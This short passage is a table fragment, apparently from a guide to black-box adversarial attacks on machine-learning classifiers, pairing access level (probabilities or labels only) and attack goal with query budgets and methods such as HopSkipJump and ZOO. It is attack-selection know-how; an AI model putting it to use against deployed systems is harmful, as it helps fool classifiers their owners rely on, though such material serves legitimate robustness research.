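| Probabilities | A small distance | 5,000 to 20,000 queries | HopSkipJump, ignoring the probabilities |
| Probabilities | A model without gradients and with few inputs | A few hundred queries or more | ZOO with a large h |
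| Labels only | Any of these goals | 5,000 to 20,000 queries | HopSkipJump |
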